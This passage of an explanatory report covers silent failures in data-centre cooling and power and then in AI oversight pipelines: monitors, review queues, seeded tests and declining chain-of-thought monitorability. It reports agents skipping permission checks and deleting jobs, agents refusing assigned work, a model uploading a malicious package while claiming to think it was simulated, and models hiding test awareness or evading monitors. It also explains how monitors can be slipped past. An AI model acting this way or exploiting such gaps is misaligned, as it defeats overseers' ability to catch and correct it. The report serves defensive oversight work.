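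| Electrical joint loosens | Joint temperature at a known current | A second supply carries half the load |
| Transfer switch sticks | Test transfer under load | The main supply rarely fails |

Some of these faults become visible only when staff combine several readings. For water, the heat that a cooling loop carries away is roughly

heat (kW) = 0.07 × flow (litres a minute) × temperature rise (°C).

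If the coolant flows at 100 litres a minute and warms by 10 degrees, it removes 70 kilowatts of heat. Nearly all the electricity that the machines use turns into heat, so in a fully liquid-cooled row this figure should match the power meter's reading. Comparing the two would have exposed the frozen flow sensor in the cooling loop. When the true flow fell to 85 litres a minute, the temperature rise would have grown to 11.8 degrees. With the sensor still reading 100, the calculated heat removal would have been 82 kilowatts, 12 more than the machines were using.

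The pressure drop across a filter needs a similar correction. In most pipework, it rises with roughly the square of the flow, so dividing the drop by the flow squared gives a measure of how clogged the loop is. Suppose a clean filter has a drop of 20 kilopascals at 100 litres a minute, and clogging doubles this to 40. Once the pump has reached full speed and the flow has fallen to 70, the drop is only 19.6. An alarm on pressure alone would stop just as the problem became serious. (For very fine filters, the drop is closer to proportional to the flow, so engineers should check the relationship when the filter is new.)

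Tests of coolant samples detect only what the laboratory looks for. A Tom's Hardware article reposted on SoylentNews describes a bacterium found in water that contractors had used to flush a new cooling loop at a data centre for Meta in Cheyenne, Wyoming. The city's laboratory found it in waste water during a routine test for faecal bacteria, and an official said the city did not normally test for it. Nobody knows where the bacterium came from, and the case does not show that it grew in the loop.

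### Batteries and switchgear

Backup batteries carry the load between the loss of the main supply and the start of the generators. A battery's voltage while it is on charge is a poor guide to how long it would last. Suppose a battery meant to last ten minutes has lost 40 per cent of its capacity and now lasts about six. If the generators start within a minute, nobody notices the loss. But if a generator fails to start and a technician needs eight minutes to start it by hand, the battery runs out first. Regular discharge tests would reveal the problem before then. AI sites may need these tests more often because, as Malik reported, swings in demand there wear batteries out faster.

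Switchgear, the equipment that connects and disconnects electrical circuits, has a similar weakness at its joints. A loose joint has a higher resistance, and the heat it produces rises with the square of the current. When two supplies share the load equally, each joint produces a quarter of the heat it would if its supply carried the whole load. A joint that is 15 degrees warmer than its surroundings looks harmless, but it would be about 60 degrees warmer if the other supply failed. Technicians who check joints with a thermal camera should therefore also record the current. They can also compare the joints on the three phases of the same circuit, although this won't reveal the fault if the same person left all three loose.

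Spare equipment can hide faults too. If a chiller (a machine that cools water) loses capacity, the controls may start a spare, and the water stays cold. Data Center Frontier's *2025 Data Center Failures* warns that shared pipes, controls, power feeds or operating procedures can make several chillers fail together (a common-mode failure).

### What outage surveys count

The Uptime Institute, which certifies and advises data centres, publishes the best-known outage figures. Its *Annual outage analysis 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and Weinschenk, 2026) reports that power problems caused 45 per cent of the most recent outages that had a noticeable impact, down from 54 per cent a year earlier. Among power problems, respondents to a second survey most often named failures of uninterruptible power supplies, which contain the backup batteries, followed by failures of transfer switches and generators.

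The 45 per cent figure comes from only 96 answers to Uptime's 2025 survey, so its margin of error is about ten percentage points. If the previous year's sample was about the same size, the drop could easily be due to chance. More than 450 operators answered the second survey, in February and March 2026. Respondents are anonymous and describe their own outages, and Uptime warns that answers may depend on the respondent's job. Uptime also collects news reports and company statements, but rates their accuracy as poor.

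Half of the operators in the 2025 survey reported an outage with a noticeable impact in the previous three years, compared with 74 per cent in 2020. DCD's *Number of data center fires and power failures has doubled since 2024* reports what looks like the opposite trend, using data from the Energy Incident Register. Both can be true if companies build enough new sites, because the total number of incidents can then rise while the risk at each site falls.

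These surveys reveal little about silent degradation. They record which part failed, but not how long it had been faulty. Donnellan and colleagues acknowledge that operators may not class a major slowdown as an outage, so a cluster that runs 10 per cent slow for months may never appear in the results. They also say that the causes and frequency of failures at large AI training sites are not yet well understood, because most of these sites opened only recently.

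### Two cooling failures

Room temperature is often a late sign of a cooling failure. On June 15, 2021, the chilled water supply for a computer room at Brookhaven National Laboratory failed at about 11 a.m. Latif (2021), in *SDCC Cooling Outage in CDCE on 6/15/21*, reports that the room warmed up until monitoring software shut the computers down at about 1 p.m. Technicians repaired the water supply by about 2:30 p.m. The software protected the equipment, but an alarm on the flow or temperature of the chilled water could have given up to two hours' more notice.

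A liquid-cooled AI row may have much less time. If its loop holds 500 litres of water and the machines produce 70 kilowatts of heat, the water warms by two degrees a minute, or 20 degrees in ten minutes, once it can no longer pass its heat to the building's cooling system.

An early warning may not prevent an outage. CME Group, one of the world's largest derivatives exchanges, runs its markets from a CyrusOne data centre in Aurora, Illinois. CyrusOne first told clients about emerging problems at 4:19 a.m. Central time on November 27, 2025, according to a confidential report described in Bloomberg Law's *CME Data Center Woes Started 12 Hours Before Markets Opened* (2025). Doherty, Almeida and colleagues (2025) report that CME's email announcing a trading halt arrived at 9:41 p.m. Eastern time, more than 16 hours later.

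The fault began when staff and contractors did not follow the procedure for draining the cooling towers before a freeze, CyrusOne said in a statement quoted in Energy Connects' *CME Data Center Outage Caused by Human Error, CyrusOne Says* (2025). The cooling system became overloaded and temperatures rose. CME said the first repair attempts made the problem worse and eventually caused several chillers to fail. The site never lost power, so monitoring of the electricity supply would not have detected the fault.

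CME had a backup data centre near New York but decided not to switch to it, because the information it had pointed to a short outage. Trading stopped for more than ten hours. The published accounts do not include the sensor readings, so it is unclear how much cooling reserve was left when CyrusOne sent its first notice. The forecast repair time was a weak basis for staying, because the people making the repair had not yet found one that worked. CME could instead have set a time limit in advance, such as switching if cooling was not back within an hour. Such a rule would sometimes cause an unnecessary switch, which also disrupts an exchange.

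## Monitors and human reviewers of AI systems

An AI agent can delete the wrong files even when the data centre's chips, power and cooling all work. An agent is a model that works through a task by taking actions, such as running commands or sending messages, sometimes for hours with nobody watching. The oversight tools that should catch such errors can fail silently, just as a cooling alarm can.

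### An oversight pipeline

Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a day. Software logs the actions and selects some for checking. An automated monitor, usually another language model, scores each selected action for how dangerous it looks. Actions that score above a threshold enter a queue, where a person reviews them. If the person finds a problem, somebody stops the agent or repairs the damage.

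| Step | Silent fault | Health measure |
|---|---|---|
| Activity log | The log omits a new tool | Share of all actions in the log |
| Selection | A rule exempts some actions | Share of each type of action that reaches the monitor |
| Automated monitor | Software cuts long inputs short, or counts a time-out as a pass | Share of items the monitor read in full |
| Score threshold | Scores shift after a model update | Scores on a fixed set of cases |
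| Review queue | The backlog grows | Age of the oldest unreviewed item |
| Human decision | Approval becomes routine | Recall on seeded test cases, disagreement on re-review |
| Intervention | The stop comes late or does not work | Time from flag to stop in a drill |

The company stops a harmful action only if every step works. Suppose the log contains 95 per cent of actions, 90 per cent of those reach the monitor, and the monitor reads 97 per cent of them in full. If the monitor flags 80 per cent of the harmful actions it reads in full, and reviewers recognise 90 per cent of those, the pipeline catches about 60 per cent of all harmful actions. This calculation assumes that harmful actions are spread evenly. If they all go through a tool that the log omits, the pipeline catches none.

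### Activity outside the monitor

When engineers give agents a new tool and forget to connect it to the log, records from the old tools keep arriving. A heartbeat from the logging program doesn't detect the gap, because the program is running properly. Measuring coverage requires a separate count of actions, such as one from a network gateway that carries all the agents' traffic. If the gateway counts a million actions and the log holds 930,000, then 7 per cent are missing, and comparing the counts for each tool shows which tools' records are missing.

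Anthropic disclosed a large gap of this kind in a risk report on August 14, 2026. The company uses classifiers, programs that sort text into harmful and harmless, to block help with biological weapons. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the classifiers did not run on contractors' chats from May 2025 until April 2026. About 400,000 chats a day went unfiltered. Webull reports that Anthropic found no evidence of misuse but acknowledged that similar gaps might exist elsewhere. One test request that the classifiers should have blocked, sent through the contractors' interface, would probably have exposed the gap on the first day.

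thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, lists another case from the same document, in which agents with access to sensitive resources ran without monitoring. Old instructions had led one agent to start helper agents that skipped permission checks. A helper deleted a large number of jobs, and that is how staff discovered the gap. Anthropic believes the deletion was a mistake, but it has no monitoring record to check.

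Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that by the end of August the company had extended its after-the-fact monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents. It was also building controls to keep employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards. OpenAI claims broader coverage for its newest model, GPT-6 Astra. Its *Safety overview* (2026), published with the model on September 3, describes monitoring of complete records of the work that Astra and similar models do inside the company, and of all tool-using work by Astra outside it.

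Some gaps in monitoring are deliberate. Claude Code normally asks users to approve commands before it runs them. In "auto mode" a classifier decides instead. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that some actions skip the classifier, including reading files, which changes nothing, and editing files inside the project folder, where users can review the changes afterwards.

Users also create gaps. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June almost half the active users of the command-line version had written a rule letting some commands run without approval. Nearly all of these users had a rule broad enough to allow effectively any command. The share with a rule was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Each rule bypasses approval indefinitely, and no single rule would look alarming to its author. Auto mode suspends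 the broadest rules, but they apply again when the user leaves it.

### Inputs and scores

A language model used as a monitor can read only a limited amount of text at once. If the monitor accepts 100,000 tokens and an agent's session runs to 300,000, the software may send it only the first third and record the whole session as checked. The remedy is to log how much of each item the monitor received.

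The software also needs a rule for when the monitor doesn't answer in time. Counting a time-out as a pass keeps the agents working, but if 1 per cent of a million daily checks time out, the records show 10,000 unchecked actions as safe each day. Long inputs probably time out most often, so unchecked actions would be most common in the sessions where agents do the most. Blocking the action is safer until the monitor has an outage, because then every agent stops and staff are tempted to switch the monitor off. At the least, the records need a separate "not checked" status, and somebody has to watch how many items have it.

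Engineers sometimes restrict a monitor's input on purpose. Auto mode's classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, which might lead it to allow something dangerous. It doesn't receive the results of earlier commands either. If the agent cancels a job that the user never named, the classifier cannot determine whether the agent looked up the job's number or invented it. Anthropic accepted this limitation to make the classifier harder to manipulate.

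A monitor's threshold can become unsuitable when its scores shift. Suppose harmful actions score 80 on average and harmless ones 40, with standard deviations of 10 and 12, and the monitor flags anything above 70. It then catches 84 per cent of harmful actions and flags 0.62 per cent of harmless ones. If an update to the monitor's underlying model lowers every score by ten points, recall drops to 50 per cent. Reviewers will probably welcome the change, because false alarms also fall from about 6,200 a day to about 430.

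Scoring a fixed set of saved cases before and after each update would reveal the shift, much as repeating a standard calculation reveals a slow GPU. Researchers have written comparatively little about keeping such checks valid over time. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) classified 262 papers related to validating AI agents and assigned only 14 mainly to change over time, compared with 105 to agents' behaviour. One person screened the papers, and the counts do not measure their quality.

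Anthropic has published the trade-offs of the thresholds it uses in auto mode. The first stage is a quick yes-or-no check, set to flag anything doubtful. The second stage uses longer reasoning to check whatever the first one flags.

| | False alarms among 10,000 real actions | Misses among 52 real dangerous actions | Misses among 1,000 artificial data thefts |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
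| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

On a million harmless actions, the second stage would cut false alarms from 85,000 to 4,000, but it also more than doubles the misses on real dangerous actions. The miss rate was measured on only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 8 to 30 per cent. It could also be higher, because the 52 cases include only actions that an employee refused or someone later flagged, and so leave out dangerous actions that nobody noticed. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had authorised the action. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" some work has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the code's history.

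### The review queue

Suppose the monitor flags 220 items a day and reviewers can handle 200. The reviewers still complete 200 a day, so a chart of their output looks healthy. After 60 days the backlog is 1,200 items. If reviewers always take the oldest first, a new flag waits six days. If they take the newest or the highest-scoring first, some items may have waited two months. The average wait for completed items also looks good in that case, because it leaves out the ones still waiting.

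The age of the oldest unreviewed item reveals a review backlog unless software closes old items automatically, as Metrorail's did with its alarms. Items closed this way should therefore stay recorded as unreviewed.

A problem can also go unreviewed for days because nothing added it to a reviewer's queue. According to Webull, Anthropic's August report includes a case in which Claude agents refused parts of an assigned task and staff did not notice until a manual review three days later. In three days, an agent that takes one action every five seconds would take about 52,000 actions.

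### Routine approval

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97 per cent of the individual actions it asks them about. Its earlier account of auto mode gave 93 per cent. A high approval rate doesn't prove inattention, because most commands are harmless. If one in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9 per cent. Users do reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude presents, although they may reject a plan simply because they want something different.

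Anthropic measured attention more directly by paying 1,053 professional testers to do programming work in a test environment. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command, which would never run. The testers did not know which of their behaviours the study was measuring. Anthropic also ran the classifier on the same commands. The breakdown below comes from the company's published totals.

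| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6 per cent of the commands and the classifier 89 per cent. Blocking every command that either one flagged would have caught 89.6 per cent, so the human check added almost nothing. Testers caught only 5 per cent of the commands that the classifier missed, which suggests that the same commands were hard for both to catch. Testers' attention also seemed to fade, as they caught about 17 per cent of the commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more earlier requests.

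The study probably understates how well people protect their own systems, because the testers had nothing of their own at stake. People with long sessions may also have differed from those with short ones. Anthropic ran the study while deciding whether to make auto mode the default, so an independent replication would be valuable. But the gap is so wide that even much more careful reviewers would do worse than the classifier on commands like these. Anthropic still recommends personal review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

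Its evidence from real use is weaker. Among sessions that its safety monitoring flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The comparison also leaves out harm that the monitoring did not flag.

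Companies can check reviewers without inventing cases by having a second reviewer recheck a sample of closed items. Raw agreement between the two is misleading when nearly everything passes. Two people who each approve 97 per cent of items at random will agree 94.2 per cent of the time. If real reviewers with the same approval rates agree on 96 per cent, the chance correction used earlier for pairs of models gives (0.96 − 0.942)/(1 − 0.942), or about 0.3 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Rechecking misses errors that both people make, so low disagreement is reassuring only if the reviewers also catch seeded cases.

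### Intervention

A reviewer's correct decision may still come too late. While a reviewer spends half an hour on a flag, an agent that acts every five seconds takes 360 more actions. Checking actions before they run avoids this problem. Inside Anthropic, auto mode flagged commands that would have destroyed training jobs running on hundreds of GPUs, and it did so before any of the commands ran.

If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. Testers in the study usually accepted this kind of request, but one that follows several blocks is unusual and may get more attention than one in a long run of routine requests.

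Stopping an agent can do damage too. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* points out that an immediate stop can be hazardous when a robot is balancing or carrying a load. By analogy, an agent stopped halfway through moving a database could leave some records in neither place. A drill on a copy of the system would show how long a stop takes, whether the person on duty has the authority to order it, and what state it leaves the system in.

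### Seeded test cases

A seeded test case imitates a dangerous action that a reviewer should reject, and it tests the pipeline from end to end. Engineers have to insert it where agents' actions normally enter the log, because a case given directly to the monitor tests only the monitor. A correction to Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for its model Claude Mythos Preview made a related distinction three days after publication. It clarified that staff had tried to defeat one key component of the system that monitors training, but had not tested the full system in this way.

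A perfect score on a small test is weaker evidence than it looks. If the pipeline misses a share p of cases, the chance that it catches all of n seeded cases is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5 per cent gives the largest miss rate that the result leaves reasonably possible:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n.

If a pipeline misses none of 100 test cases, the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on its miss rate is 3 per cent. A pipeline that misses 3 per cent of such cases would pass this test about one time in 20. One miss in 100 raises the bound to 4.7 per cent, and two misses raise it to 6.2 per cent. Showing that the miss rate is below 0.1 per cent requires about 3,000 cases with none missed.

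The bound also applies only to cases like the seeded ones. Suppose all 100 seeded cases came from short sessions, but a tenth of real harmful actions occur in long sessions, where truncation makes the monitor miss half of them. The overall miss rate is then at least 5 per cent, despite the perfect test score. Auto mode's results showed a similar gap, with three times as many misses on real dangerous actions as on artificial data thefts. A test set should therefore include every tool, both long and short sessions, and harmful actions near the end of sessions as well as the beginning.

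Regular seeding helps show when a fault began. If ten seeded cases enter each day and recall falls overnight from 95 to 50 per cent, the chance that the monitor catches all ten the next day is one in 1,000. A fall to 85 per cent takes longer to detect, because the monitor still catches all ten on one day in five. A cumulative-sum chart of the daily misses would combine the evidence from several days.

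Engineers may tune a monitor to the cases they know, so some test cases must stay hidden from them. The AI safety company Apollo Research withheld cases in this way when it tested auto mode by inserting artificial attacks into records of real programming work. Anthropic strengthened the classifier after seeing some of the successful attacks, and Apollo then repeated the test with attacks Anthropic had not seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks that the old version had missed, but missed about 2 per cent of those that the old version had caught. Across both groups, the miss rate fell from 12 to 7 per cent. Anthropic cautions that this rate does not apply to real traffic, because the attacks were designed to find weaknesses.

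Human reviewers can also learn to recognise seeded cases, and then score well on the test without reading other items more carefully. Frequent seeding makes dangerous cases more common in the review queue than they are in normal operation. That may keep reviewers alert, but their recall could fall if the seeding stopped.

### Loss of monitorability

Many monitors also read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers or acts. In experiments published in 2025, OpenAI gave a monitor a programming agent's chain of thought as well as its actions. The monitor was very successful at flagging attempts to cheat on software tests. Such monitors work better on some models than on others, and researchers call this property of a model its monitorability.

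Monitorability declined with GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI found that Astra had more control over its written reasoning than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. Astra could sometimes avoid detection under adversarial conditions. OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than Sol overall. It also saw no sign that Astra hid encoded reasoning in ordinary text. OpenAI nevertheless calls the decrease in monitorability "substantial" in the model's system card (a developer's report on a model's abilities and risks), as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. The Stack also reports that OpenAI's chief scientist is deeply worried by the trend.

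Most health measures do not show this kind of loss. The monitor runs, the threshold is unchanged and the queue is short, but the text has become less informative. Scores on saved test cases do not change either, because an older model wrote those cases. Engineers have to produce new test cases with each new model.

The loss also makes a falling number of flags harder to interpret. In a simulation with more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. This could mean that Astra misbehaved about half as often, if the monitor's recall was the same for both models, or just as often, if recall was about half as high for Astra. OpenAI's other evaluations support the first reading, but the flag count alone is consistent with both.

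Faults in training can make a model harder to monitor. During reinforcement learning, a grading program rewards the model for good results. If the program also receives the chain of thought, the model may learn to write reasoning that earns a high grade and to leave out what a monitor would need. AI Safety Turkey's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* reports that Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview disclosed such an error. The grading program had access to the chain of thought in about 8 per cent of reinforcement-learning episodes. Anthropic was unsure how large the effect was, but acknowledged that the error might have changed how much the model reasons out of view and how well it keeps secrets.

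Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* adds that the error went unnoticed for a long time and also affected two earlier models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A separate error had already exposed the reasoning in fewer Opus 4.6 episodes, and Redwood Research argues that Anthropic should have changed its development process after discovering that earlier error. The August risk report estimated the leak at 2.7 per cent of episodes for the later models Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Webull reports that new controls are meant to bring it below 0.1 per cent. The 2.7 per cent is a lower bound, so the leak may not have shrunk from the earlier 8 per cent.

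Engineers could find such a leak with a seeded test, in which they put a unique marker in the reasoning of some training episodes and search the grading program's input for it. If 8 per cent of episodes leak at random, 36 marked episodes give a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one leak. If 0.1 per cent leak, the same chance requires about 3,000 marked episodes. Real leaks probably cluster in particular training tasks, so engineers would need to mark some episodes in each task.

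Changes in model design could make models even harder to monitor. According to Fortune (2026), Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass data through the same layers several times and can therefore do more of their work without producing text. Several safety experts told Fortune that other companies might copy the design and go further, though it had not necessarily made Astra itself harder to monitor. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry standard.

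In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) write that companies can also monitor hardware, prompts, internal computations and outputs. They warn that monitoring has substantial limitations wherever developers apply it, and they recommend several layers of safeguards. Auto mode's classifier is a useful second layer because it evaluates commands without reading the reasoning, so it is unaffected when the reasoning becomes less informative. However, two monitors built on similar language models would still share some errors.

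### When the system reacts to the test

An AI model may behave differently when it recognises a test, whereas a pump behaves the same with a sensor attached. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that researchers examined Mythos Preview's internal calculations during tests of its behaviour and found signs, in about 29 per cent of the transcripts, that the model suspected a test but didn't write so.

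Suppose a model behaves well in all of 1,000 tests. By the formula for seeded cases, its rate of bad behaviour should be below 0.3 per cent. If it behaved well in 290 of them only because it recognised them as tests, 710 informative tests remain and the bound rises to 0.42 per cent. This small correction assumes that the model recognises tests at random. But the model may recognise a test because it offers an unusually tempting opportunity to do harm. It would then behave well in the tests that matter most, and no number of successful tests would put a bound on its rate of bad behaviour outside them.

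What a model writes about its situation is not a reliable guide either. In one incident that Anthropic investigated in 2026, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. The model repeatedly wrote that it believed it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it was on the real internet, and its actions were consistent with knowing that it was. When Anthropic edited the transcript to make a simulation less plausible, the model acknowledged a greater chance of real harm and still took offensive actions.

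Calculations based on recall have a similar weakness, because they treat misses as random. On that assumption, a monitor that catches 80 per cent of harmful actions has about a one in ten million chance of missing ten in a row. But if a model keeps to one kind of action that the monitor always misses, all ten pass. A second monitor helps only if it detects that kind of action. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* acknowledges that a model could in principle avoid any noticeable misbehaviour for months because it might get caught. Anthropic considers this very unlikely for models up to Opus 4.6, but gives its record with earlier models less weight when assessing Mythos Preview, because the jump in ability was larger.

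### Ordinary faults

Many of the faults developers have recorded are nevertheless ordinary engineering faults. The missing filters on contractors' chats, the reasoning exposed to the grading program and the unmonitored helper agents did not depend on a model recognising a test. Coverage counts and test requests can find such faults however the model behaves. Finding them also matters if a model does try to avoid detection, because it does not need to evade a monitor that is not running. The record is biased, though, because it would not include faults that a model had concealed.

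The *Alignment Risk Update* reports errors in Anthropic's training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes during the development of Mythos Preview. Anthropic did not think these errors posed a significant safety risk at the model's level of ability, but judged that the same standard of rigour would be insufficient for more capable models. One of its checks, for training tasks that reward cheating, found numerous problems but missed others, and Anthropic had not measured how effective the check was.

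*Evaluation Blindness*, the August 2026 preprint on silent failures, counts 19 of 36 incidents (53 per cent) as silent, but chance alone leaves a range of roughly 37 to 68 per cent. Bajaj alone decided which incidents counted as silent. A second person, who had written one of the studies the preprint cites, agreed on the type of failure in all 20 sampled incidents, but this agreement did not cover whether they were silent. Without the five failures of evaluation, which count as silent by definition, the share is 14 out of 31, or 45 per cent. The preprint also miscalculates five weighted failures in 100,000 requests as 50 per cent of a budget of one per 1,000, when the correct figure is 5 per cent.

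The differences between types of failure are more believable than the total. None of the four real infrastructure failures was silent, and Bajaj gives a median detection time of two hours for infrastructure failures, compared with 30 days for evaluation failures. Both medians are rough with so few incidents, but it is plausible that infrastructure failures are detected sooner, because an overloaded server returns errors while a broken evaluation can keep producing normal scores.
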